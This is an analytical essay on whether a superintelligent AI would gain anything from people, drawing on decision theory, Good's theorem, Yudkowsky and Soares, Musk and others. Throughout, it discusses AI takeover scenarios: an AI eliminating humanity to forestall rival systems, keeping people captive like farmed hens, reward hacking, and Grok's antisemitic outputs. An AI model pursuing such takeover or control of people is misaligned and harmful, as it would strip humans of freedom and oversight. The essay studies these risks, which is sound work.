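# What an advanced AI system could gain from information about people and engagement with them

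## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

An advanced AI system might have practical reasons to learn about people and keep dealing with them. People know things, do work, own property and run the power stations and factories that computers depend on. AI researchers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether any of this would still matter to a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Some think such a system could get nearly everything people offer in other ways that use fewer resources. Others think people would stay useful for a long time, perhaps indefinitely.

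The benefits they have in mind are quite various. People might serve an AI as:

- an object of study, as evidence about evolution, minds and societies (and even, on one proposal, about aliens the AI might some day meet);
- a trading partner, producing some goods while the AI spends its own effort on others;
- a source of goals, since an AI built to serve people has to find out what they want (the off-switch game is a well-known formal model of this);
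- a supply of training data and feedback, such as text, demonstrations and ratings;
- advisers on particular tasks, with a judgement or a local fact that the AI lacks;
- physical labour, for as long as robots cannot mine, build and repair everything themselves;
- a source of consent, from the owners, voters and officials who could otherwise get in the way.

All of these give people instrumental value, which is value as a means to some other goal. A farmer values a tractor this way, and sells it when a better one comes along. Parents mostly value their children for their own sake, which philosophers call final value, and wouldn't trade them for others. An AI that cared about people for their own sake would need no further reason to keep them. The dispute is about AI systems that lack such concern or whose concern nobody can rely on. The source-of-goals case is a little less clear, because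 an AI whose goal is to give people what they want does have a goal about people. But what it gains from questioning them is still only a means to meeting that goal.

### Four questions that often run together

The claim that people are useful to an AI supports the conclusion that people will be all right only if four things are true. Writers often treat evidence for one of them as evidence for the rest.

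People almost certainly hold information an AI could use. Billions of people know things that nobody has written down, such as why a particular factory pump keeps failing or what they would say if offered a deal. But plenty of true information makes no difference to any decision, and an AI would have other uses for its effort.

An AI could need information about people without needing living people. Much of what humanity knows exists as recorded human information, meaning the text, data, scans and other traces that people have already left behind, which an AI can use without them. Continuing engagement means dealing with living people over time by questioning them, observing them, trading with them or working with them. An AI that needs only the records has a reason to protect and copy them. Storing even detailed scans of a great many people would take only a small fraction of a solar system's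 resources. The argument for continuing engagement must therefore be based on something the records lack, such as answers to questions nobody has asked yet or preferences that people have yet to form.

It also matters how long the benefit lasts. A benefit can be large for ten years and then disappear, either because the AI has learned what it set out to learn or because it has found a substitute that takes fewer resources. One generation of people might supply all the data on human behaviour that an AI could ever use, and a generation is a short time for a system that could run for thousands of years.

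An AI system that gains from people will not necessarily treat them well. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes an imaginary corporation, Omniscience, that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. The companions connect to a central AI, which combines what it learns about each customer into a model of human society too complex for any person to understand. The AI can predict which products and ideas will spread, and it knows in detail who influences whom. The chief executive, who cannot follow the model, tells the AI to maximise profits. Hibbard expects that it would then commit harmful acts wherever it could find a way around the legal consequences. The AI depends on living customers and gains a great deal from talking to them all day, but this does not protect them.

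*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes a more hopeful comparison with bees. Bees pollinate crops, which is not trivial to replace, so humans have an active incentive to improve the welfare of bees, and an AI might nurture humans for similar reasons. But the beekeeper only has an incentive to do what keeps the bees pollinating, and an AI might only have an incentive to do what keeps people informative or productive. That could include keeping people healthy and educated, but also keeping them captive.

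### The value of information

Labour and consent are not information, but most of the other benefits are at least partly so, and decision theory has an exact way to price information. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts, less the cost of learning it:

value of information = (expected payoff of the best act chosen after learning) − (expected payoff of the best act chosen now) − (cost of learning)

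An expected payoff is an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. The "after learning" term averages over every answer the agent might receive, because the agent does not know in advance which one it will get.

Suppose an AI is considering a project that succeeds only if the people it affects go along with it. The project is worth +10 if they do and −8 if they don't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The AI puts the probability that they will go along at 0.6. Starting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, which is more than 0, so without more information the AI goes ahead. If it could first get a perfectly reliable answer, it would start the project in the 60% of cases where the answer is yes and leave it alone otherwise, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The answer is therefore worth 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, before subtracting any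 downside of asking.

If the AI is instead 99% confident of a yes, starting at once is worth 9.82 and deciding after a perfect answer is worth 9.90, so the answer is worth 0.08. That is a fortieth of its earlier value, though the question and the truthful informant are the same. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, the AI asks in the first case but not in the second. In this example the answer is worth most, about 4.4, when the AI gives a yes a probability of 4/9, where it is indifferent between acting and staying out.

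Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that the everyday description of the value of information, the change in expected value from before learning to after, can mislead. In the example, an AI that starts with a probability of 0.6 for "yes" and then hears "no" sees its expected payoff drop from 2.8 to 0, even though the answer saved it from a loss of 8.

Real informants are fallible, which further reduces the value of their answers. If people are right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, then at 0.6 confidence an answer is worth 1.36 instead of 3.2. If they are right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the AI would go ahead even after hearing "no". At 99% confidence, even an answer from someone who is right 80% of the time is worth nothing. To be useful here, a person has to be reliable enough to change what the AI does, not just right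 more often than chance.

A confident AI may still have reason to ask, though, because high stakes can make small doubts worth resolving. If both payoffs are multiplied by a million, the perfect answer at 99% confidence is worth 80,000, while the burden of a conversation presumably stays the same. Whether asking remains worthwhile as a system becomes more capable depends on how doubt, stakes and the burden of asking change relative to each other, and they need not all change in the same direction.

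The same formula separates the value of records from the value of people. The value of engaging with living people is what the AI expects to achieve with both the records and the people, minus what it expects to achieve with the records alone, minus the extra cost of the people. If reading the archive takes the AI from 0.6 to 0.99, even a perfect informant can add only the remaining 0.01.

### Good's theorem

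In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected payoff. As Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. On one view of probability, a horse's chance of winning is correct relative to the facts it is based on, whether those are only who the jockey is or many further facts as well. Ayer asked why anyone would then rather bet using the chance based on more facts.

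Good's set-up has an agent choosing among acts A₁, A₂ and so on, with hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Write uᵢⱼ for the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. An agent that chooses now expects

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Now let it first make an observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, and choose its act afterwards. It then expects

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Since exactly one of the results must occur, the first expression equals maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ. The two expressions then differ only in the order of taking the maximum and summing over results. The agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, but it could also pick the same act for all of them, as the agent that chooses now must, so it cannot expect to do worse. It expects to do strictly better unless one act is best whatever the result, which is why the informant who is right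 60% of the time was worth nothing in the example above.

Ramsey had proved much the same result before his death in 1930, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Torsell also points to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation, which means that on learning E it replaces its probability for H with its earlier probability for H given E. It also assumes that the observation requires no money, time or computation, that the same acts remain open afterwards, and that making the observation does not itself affect whether those acts succeed. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" before examining what the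 proof assumes.

The last assumption is the least likely to hold when the source is a person. Asking people whether they would accept a project tells them that someone is planning it. They may then object, prepare or bargain, so an AI that would have gained from surprise loses something by asking. Lying is less of a problem for the theorem than it seems, because P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) is the agent's own estimate of how the informant will answer if Hᵢ is true. An agent that knows how often someone lies can discount the answer accordingly. An agent that misjudges the informant's honesty can still end up worse off, because the guarantee applies to the agent's own expectations rather than to actual outcomes.

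Good also responded to Ayer, who had asked why people should use the evidence they already have. The theorem seems to cover only new experiments, but Good replied that existing evidence is a kind of record, and consulting a record is itself an observation. The theorem therefore supports reading a library in the same way as it supports questioning a witness. It gives an ideal agent a reason not to ignore free information about people, but no reason to prefer living people to the archive. In practice, using either source takes at least some time or resources, so the choice between them depends on how much each adds and how much it takes to use.

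### Early arguments that machines will need people

The claim that machines would need people is much older than computers. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, who later wrote *Erewhon*. Butler predicted that machines would become the dominant race and that man would be to them what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought they would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build the next generation. He argued that losing mankind would leave the machines as badly off as Britain would be if it lost all its animals and all its foreign trade at once.

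Butler wavered about how long this would last. He wrote that the making of new machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he called people indispensable only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". He granted that this may happen, since people are keen to bring it about. The promise of kindness did not reconcile him to the prospect, and he ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine.

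In 2012 Kaj Sotala was drafting a survey of responses to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. One section, "They Will Need Us", covered the claim that AI poses no great risk because it will always need something that humans have. So far it included only Butler and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Sotala asked readers online for other arguments that destroying humanity would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable. He excluded the argument from trade because he already had enough sources for it.

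The replies did not fill the gap very well. One reader pointed out that even if Lucas were right, being unable to prove its own Gödel sentence would give an AI little reason to regret having killed everyone. Another passed on a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge that people would be a kind of backup, because if all the machines failed, humans would eventually build them again. *Living with AGI* later revived the backup idea, proposing that an AI keep a small human population as caretakers. A response to it suggests that sealed, highly redundant systems might be more robust than people, who bring biological and political instability. Several of Sotala's readers also pointed out that an AI could need humans and still treat them terribly.

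Sotala wrote the survey with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and it came out as a technical report in 2013. Introducing *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala (2013) called it the first comprehensive survey of the field, with over 250 references. The journal version, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), lists as reasons for doing nothing about AGI that it is too distant, that it carries little risk, and that human extinction would not matter, but does not list the idea that AGI will need people.

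Two related ideas do appear in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. The first comes from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who held that a single computer will always lose to the distributed intelligence of a society, so superintelligence would come from integrating everyone on Earth into a "global brain". Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that AGIs could copy themselves and form their own society. The second is the argument from comparative advantage, which holds that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by harming them. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it, even if it is worse at producing everything. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply with the economic historian Gregory Clark's account of British working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always a wage at which the horses could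 have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the argument assumes an AI would lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate its human trading partners, replace them with better ones, and trade with those.

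## The view that a superintelligence would gain little from people

The reply that people could go the way of British working horses applies to more than trade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the same reasoning to almost anything people might do for an AI. They do so in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its long online supplement. In the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* they answer a long list of hopes about superintelligence, and two points recur. People aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. The first point is part of an argument that runs roughly as follows:

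1. For almost any goal an AI might have, free and healthy people are not the cheapest means of achieving it.
2. A superintelligence could find the cheaper means and build them.
3. So being useful will not keep people alive, free and well.
4. Only an AI that cares about people, at least a little, would keep them that way.

Because of the words "free and healthy", premise 1 covers more than jobs that machines do better than people. It is also true of jobs that people do best, if captive people would do them more cheaply. The last step assumes that an AI with no use for people wouldn't leave them alone, which Soares argues for separately.

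### Symmetry, hens and horses

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first premise with an imaginary AI that loves symmetry. They chose symmetry because it is more neutral than beauty or truth (which Elon Musk's company xAI wants its AI to value), so readers are less tempted to assume that good things come with it. They argue that the AI would have better options than keeping people around for their left-right symmetry or the many car wheels they make. It could rearrange a person's atoms into something more symmetrical, and replace human industry with factories that make symmetrical objects faster.

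If an AI valued some odd notion of symmetry on which human bodies scored extremely well, the people alive today still wouldn't be the best possible specimens, so it would clone the most symmetrical person or engineer new ones. It could also maintain more of them with the same resources by storing them in farms than by letting them live freely.

*Taking the AI's Perspective*, also from the supplement, generalises this into a test, which asks how to get as much of some goal X as possible, with as few resources as possible, if nothing else mattered. If a human can already see a better way to get X than leaving people free, a superintelligence presumably can too. The test doesn't predict what the superintelligence would actually do, since it might think of something even better.

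Yudkowsky had made this argument to the machine learning scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2009. Schmidhuber proposed an AI that seeks simple explanations of what it observes, and expected it to value people for their science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could build devices that expand a short "seed" number into complicated-looking output and then reveal the seed. Each seed would be a simple explanation of the output, and the devices could supply such explanations vastly faster than people could.

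Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an experiment from the late 1970s, in which Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with restrained population growth. Some beetles got worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals with a preference for larvae, but they did not learn to eat less. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the hypothesis that non-human optimisers produce humane results has failed its test. One beetle experiment is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but it illustrates well how a process can achieve its target in a way no human planner would have chosen.

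Egg-laying hens are useful to people, who have no more efficient way to make eggs, but this has not given hens good lives. Factory farms kept them in very unpleasant conditions because that produced the most eggs for the money. Farmers bred hens that lay faster, and some modern meat chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Even farmers who are fonder of their animals don't let cattle choose their mates. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, and an AI that wanted only what people produce would have no similar motive to treat people well.

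The example of the hens is probably the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on any forecast about technology. Even an AI that badly needed human workers and had no prospect of replacing them could have reasons to house them cheaply, watch them constantly and decide which of them have children.

*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses horses to show what can happen once a substitute arrives. By their figure, the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, even though horses remained useful for some farm work and for sport. Most of the other remaining horses survived because people liked them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the population would have fallen further if a company had sold artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. They expect the same to happen to cows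 if startups succeed in making beef without them. On this view, people must either stay useful or be loved, and they can't stay useful because the AI's other options keep improving.

### Whether people would add variety

One common reply is that people think differently from an AI, and a mixture of perspectives helps with most problems. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that this holds even for a superintelligence. But they answer that it could design a wide range of AI minds that could differ from each other far more than humans do and use less energy. They also think human help has already started to make AI worse at chess and often at medical diagnosis.

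The answer works well if variety is all the AI wants. But an adviser has to be right where the AI is wrong, and being different doesn't guarantee that. A random number generator, for example, is very different from a chess champion but gives terrible chess advice. An AI that designs its own advisers might also pass on mistakes it doesn't know it is making. Human minds have an advantage here because the AI didn't design them.

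This is a fairly small advantage, though. Systems that other developers built separately might have it too, and the AI could test its designed advisers against real-world results and keep the ones that catch its errors. People would be hard to replace only if they noticed something that these systems all missed and that no experiment would reveal. This seems more plausible for early AI systems that all learned from similar data than for a superintelligence that can build many kinds of mind.

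### Whether the argument assumes a single-minded AI

Francis Heylighen, the cyberneticist who wrote about the "global brain", rejects the idea that an AI wants one thing, which is suggested by asking how it could get the most X. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he starts from the frame problem, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside chess allows far more sequences than that.

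Animals and people face too many possibilities to consider, so they ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen argues that their values determine what they notice, and that these many values conflict and limit one another. Large language models have picked up a similar mixture from human writing. He says that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step. An agent that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would lose these filters and have to consider every possibility again. It couldn't finish a list of its obstacles, which would have to include termites, sunspots and nesting birds. Heylighen expects people and AI to keep working together and compensating for each other's limitations.

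Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require a single-minded AI. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they allow that an AI may have a "messy pile of urges and instincts", though one very unlike the human pile. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they argue that having many preferences could make things worse, because each distorts the others. An AI that wanted to preserve people would probably also want to change them. Humans have many conflicting values too, and they still created the factory farms that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example.

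The frame problem also rules out less than Heylighen suggests. It stops an AI from finding the best of all possible plans, but premise 2 only requires a plan that is better than keeping people free and healthy. Chess programs don't examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they beat every human player. Heylighen himself treats reward hacking as a real problem. In reward hacking, a trained system finds a loophole in the measure it is supposed to maximise, so training does sometimes lead AI systems to solutions their designers would have thought absurd.

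Heylighen's claim about human values is more important. If AI systems absorb concern for people from human writing, and keep it as they become more capable, people might be all right. But premise 4 allows for an AI that cares about people, and its caring would not show that people are useful to it. Heylighen separately argues that people would be useful, because new knowledge has to come from contact with the world and no AI could gather enough of it alone. The first part of this argument is plausible, but the second is harder to accept for an AI with its own robots, laboratories and telescopes.

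### People as makers of a rival

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no use for people and no feelings about them still wouldn't leave them alone the way people leave most plankton alone. One reason is that people take up matter and energy. Another is that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might threaten the first even if people by themselves did not. Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than making the AI's whole infrastructure robust against the next superintelligence, or than monitoring people who were trying to evade the monitoring.

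On this argument, people could have negative value to the AI, because their usefulness might be less than the resources they use plus the expected damage from any rival they might build.

Several readers objected that these downsides are tiny. One guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. Another argued that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. These are guesses, but the first reader sensibly concluded that if so little is at stake, even a faint preference for or against people would outweigh it.

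Soares replied that his post was about an AI with no such preference. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation and dispose of the originals. He also found it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states to sell to aliens. In that case, the AI would have a use for recorded human information even though the people were dead.

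The worry about a rival is strongest before an AI becomes dominant, when it can't yet watch everyone and might lose to a newcomer. The commenter who gave the one-in-a-billion figure thought that weak AI systems might kill many people during a takeover because they might have no other way to be sure people weren't a threat, and considered war between powerful AI systems a more likely cause of human extinction. But a weak AI probably still needs people to keep its power stations running. It would have more reason to seize the computer chips and stop the few people who could build a rival than to kill everyone. If several AI systems already exist, another one built by people would matter less. However, another reader pointed out that the AI systems could agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out.

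### Substitutes that nobody has built yet

Premise 1 compares people with the best alternative that physics allows. But an AI can only choose among the alternatives available at the time, and people have the advantage of already existing.

Suppose people provide an AI with 10 units of value a year, after their upkeep. A substitute would provide 12, but would take 100 units and ten years to build. At 2 extra units a year, the AI would need another fifty years to recover the 100 units, so it would break even 60 years after starting. An AI that cares equally about every year of the next thousand will build the substitute, but one that expects a newer model to replace it in twenty years won't. If the project has only an even chance of working, and the AI will keep the people if it fails, the expected break-even point moves to 110 years, and building makes sense only for an AI that looks further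 ahead than that.

So the argument holds for a long-lived superintelligence, which would build the substitute in either case. But even that system would want to keep the people until the substitute worked. Soares's examples include the same condition. He says one big reason people haven't taken cows apart is that they can't yet turn the parts into something more useful than a cow. He also writes that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. One commenter doubts that the nanotechnology this requires is possible. Ordinary robots and computers could replace people in many jobs without it, though that might take longer.

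In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI with enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to maintain itself and expand without any human labour, physical or mental. Until AI reaches that point, its dependence on human labour protects people, because an AI that killed everyone would eventually break down. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a phase, probably before fully autonomous robot factories exist, in which AI systems direct large numbers of people doing physical work. People's labour would still be useful then, even though their thinking no longer would be.

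The claims about rearranging atoms and designing endless varieties of mind therefore concern a mature superintelligence. The comparison with hens applies much earlier, to any AI powerful enough to decide how people live. The fear of a rival also applies earlier, and gives an AI that still depends on people a reason to control them.

### Bees

The comparison with bees, which people protect because crops need pollinating, seems more encouraging than the one with hens. Usefulness can't explain the difference, because both animals are useful. Part of the explanation is that bees have to fly from flower to flower to pollinate, whereas a hen can lay eggs in a cage. How an AI would treat useful people may likewise depend on whether the useful activity requires freedom. Repetitive work under supervision requires very little, but honest advice and invention probably require more, so an AI that wanted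 them would have a practical reason to leave the people involved some freedom.

This qualifies premise 1, since there may be a few jobs that only free people do well. Doing such a job protects a person only as long as nothing else does it better. Supporters of the comparison add that a more capable AI would find more ways to cooperate with people. It might, but it would also find it easier to do without them.

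### Keeping the option open

An AI might also keep people in case it needs them later. Roman Yampolskiy and three co-authors wrote an open letter in 2023 asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity, and Chakrabarti (2025) revised it. In the revised letter, Chakrabarti points out that an AI planning to turn planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and may then discover a reason to want people. Bringing them back would probably require more resources than keeping them, and resurrected people would be less inclined to trust the AI that had killed them.

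The size of this benefit depends on how hard people would be to rebuild. Let q be the probability that the AI will later find a use for living people, V the value of that use, R the cost of recreating them, and c the cost of keeping them in the meantime. An AI that has killed everyone can later recreate people for R or give up V, whichever loses it less. So

value of keeping people = q × (the smaller of V and R) − c

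If q is 1%, V is 1,000 and c is 1, and people are impossible to recreate, keeping them is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the AI can recreate them for R = 50, keeping them is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so their possible future use no longer justifies keeping them. Better records and better technology both reduce R, so this reason to keep people weakens as the AI improves. Distrust strengthens it, because distrust could make recreated people less cooperative and therefore worth less than the originals.

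The share of an AI's resources needed to keep people may also shrink. If it is only a billionth, a 1% chance of needing people is enough to justify keeping them, provided that the use would be worth more than a ten-millionth of the AI's resources and rebuilding would take at least that much. That condition is fairly easy to meet, so complete extermination looks rash even for a very capable AI. But an AI that wanted only to keep its options open would choose the way that used the fewest resources, which might be storing brain scans or keeping a small captive population.

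## The view that people would be worth studying

Some writers think people would be worth keeping because they are worth studying, and not only because an AI might later discover some other use for them. One argument is that a curious AI would find people interesting. Another is that human society is too complex to understand without watching it. A more practical argument is that people are evidence about other intelligent beings the AI might someday meet.

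### Curiosity

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he gave it the purpose of "just trying to understand the universe". Fortune (2023) reported his view that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He expected such an AI to be pro-humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not" (quoted in Scott Alexander, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, 2023), much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

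Musk repeated the claim in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected that people could be more interesting than rocks and still be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that by eliminating humanity, the AI would gain only a tiny number of extra robots, identical to those it already had, and would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people might evolve.

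This is a better argument than the one about Mars, but it depends on how an AI's interest in something changes with the amount it has. Suppose an AI has a million units of resources, of which people use one. A unit of robots scores 2 for interest and a unit of people scores 1. If the AI adds up the scores, it gains 1 by replacing the people with robots, however small their share of the resources. But suppose its interest grows with the square root of the amount, so that a hundred times as many robots are ten times as interesting. The millionth unit of robots then adds about 0.001, while the unit that people use adds 1, so the AI keeps the people.

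However, the AI could also use that unit for something new that it has none of yet. The first unit of a newly designed creature that scores 2 would be worth more than the first unit of people. Patel similarly suggested that the AI could build a million different varieties of robot. The AI would still devote resources to people only if it ran out of more interesting designs before it ran out of resources, or if it cared more about what actually happens in the world than about what it could invent.

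Musk's position also changed in 2026. He had offered curiosity as an alternative to choosing an AI's values, but he told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. In December, Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reported that he wanted to give AI American values such as freedom of thought. This seems to answer his own question about whose morality to use.

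Musk doesn't claim that curiosity guarantees anything, and he told Patel that these were "only probabilities". In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would foster humanity to see what became of it. But in the same conversation, according to the Chinese translation in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, he said that an AI a million times more intelligent than people probably wouldn't care about them, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* quotes him as hoping that "the AI is nice to us".

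### What curious scientists do

Alexander replies to Musk that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this rarely ends well for the flies. An AI that found people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness, or it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

He also expects the interest to run out. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. An intact society may also be inefficient to study. Alexander suggests that an AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, perhaps with simulated people as crude as the residents of the computer game SimCity.

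The comparison with fruit flies is a little unfair to scientists, some of whom study animals in the wild. A primatologist who wants to know how wild chimpanzees share food can't find out by dissecting them. Musk made a related point to Patel, who had observed that people aren't trying to expand the chimpanzees' territory. Musk said that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have created protected areas for them instead. Those areas also owe a lot to people who care about chimpanzees, and people have put plenty of chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity alone. So curiosity would give an AI a reason to leave some people undisturbed for some of its studies, but no reason to leave everyone undisturbed.

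Musk told Patel that if people are living in a simulation, whoever runs it will keep paying for it as long as it is interesting and end it if it becomes boring. This is roughly Alexander's objection, though Musk meant it as a reason to keep things interesting.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's claim that an AI seeking simple explanations would value people has the same weakness. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he counted art as well as science in people's favour because people often find simplicity beautiful. His prediction is the title of a 2017 piece in The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*.

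But an AI like this gains from studying a subject only while there are simpler explanations left to find. Schmidhuber accepts this, and says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* that AIs will be fascinated by life at first but lose interest once they understand it, as anybody does. In the long run, he expects them to find other AIs the most interesting source of information. He makes the same prediction in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, comparing them to frogs, which are mostly interested in other frogs. This doesn't alarm him, since people don't set out to kill all ants just because they are smarter than ants. But that is a reason to expect indifference, and indifferent AIs could still harm people, as people harm ants when they build a house without checking for them.

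### Giving an AI the right curiosity

Musk's proposal also requires building an AI with the kind of curiosity he has in mind, and Alexander doubts that anyone knows how. Developers can reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. Alexander imagines an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one would be the easiest to know completely.

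*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, describes an early failure. After xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows that an instruction about truth can go badly wrong in a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

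Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI needs curiosity to learn. They think a superintelligence could test hypotheses without being fascinated by the answers, just as chess programs win without anything like a human player's drive to win.

It is also hard to say what the right kind of curiosity would be. Human curiosity is very selective. Most people would rather know why the neighbours are moving out than how many leaves are on the neighbours' tree. A developer who wants an AI to share this preference has to specify which facts matter and how much, so making an AI curious in this way still requires choosing its values.

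### Complexity

Tom Dekan argues in *AI Needs Us?* that an AI trying to learn as much as possible would have to keep people, because no model of them could be complete. He bases this on two ideas from computer science and one from physics.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million ones in a row have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The first million digits of pi look random, but their complexity is also low because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible records have a program more than ten bits shorter than the record, where a bit is the information in one flip. Dekan suggests that the shortest program that produces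 a complete record of a person's life, including every moment and thought, might be as long as the record.

Computational irreducibility is about the time it takes to predict a process, rather than the length of its description. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without working out what happens on each day in between. A computationally irreducible process has no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what it will do is to go through every step. Some very simple processes seem to be irreducible. For example, in a row of black and white cells, each cell's next colour can depend only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. For some rules like this, nobody has found a way to learn the millionth row without working out the earlier ones. The rules are very short, so a process can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still offer no shortcut.

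The idea from physics is chaos, in which tiny initial differences become large ones later. Dekan's example is a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about balls on a billiard table. Predicting the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing next to the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe.

Dekan is probably right that no AI could predict human history in detail. But irreducibility only means that something has to go through the steps, and a computer might do that much faster than the original society. Because of chaos, the simulated society would soon diverge from the real one, but it could still show what societies tend to do, just as a climate model can describe typical winters without predicting the weather on a particular day. How good a model of people could be is an empirical question. Dekan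 replies that an accurate enough simulation would contain conscious beings and that switching it off would kill them, but this would trouble only an AI that already cared about such beings.

One commenter on Dekan's essay objected that, by the same reasoning, an AI devoted to learning as much as possible would build ever larger computers to find more digits of pi, which can only be learned by computing them. The commenter said the AI could use the atoms in people to make these computers. Dekan answered that an AI would prefer to study more complex phenomena, and that humanity is more complex than pi.

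By Kolmogorov's measure, humanity is more complex than pi, because a short program can produce as many digits of pi as anyone wants. But random noise is more complex than humanity. Alexander had already warned that an AI whose curiosity followed a formal measure of complexity might want to replace people with noise. Dekan needs a measure on which people score higher than both pi and noise. Someone could perhaps define one, but an AI guided by it, like the AI that loved symmetry, could build things that scored higher than people.

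### Why unpredictable things can be useless

The complexity argument is weaker still for an AI that wants knowledge as a means to something else. Suppose someone offers an AI a record of a million coin flips. The AI can't predict or compress the record, so reading it would provide a million bits of new information. But if none of the AI's choices depend on how the coins landed, reading the record won't change what it does. The formula for the value of information then gives the record a value of zero, and reading it takes time.

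Suppose someone takes bets on those flips at even odds, with a stake of 1 on each. The AI can only expect to break even without the record, but it can win a million with it. The coins are as unpredictable as before, and the record has become valuable only because a decision now depends on it. In the earlier example of the project that needed people's cooperation, one reliable yes-or-no answer was worth 3.2, although it contained less than one bit of information.

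Much of what makes people hard to predict probably matters little. Perhaps no program can predict which foot someone will put first on the stairs tomorrow, but very few plans depend on it.

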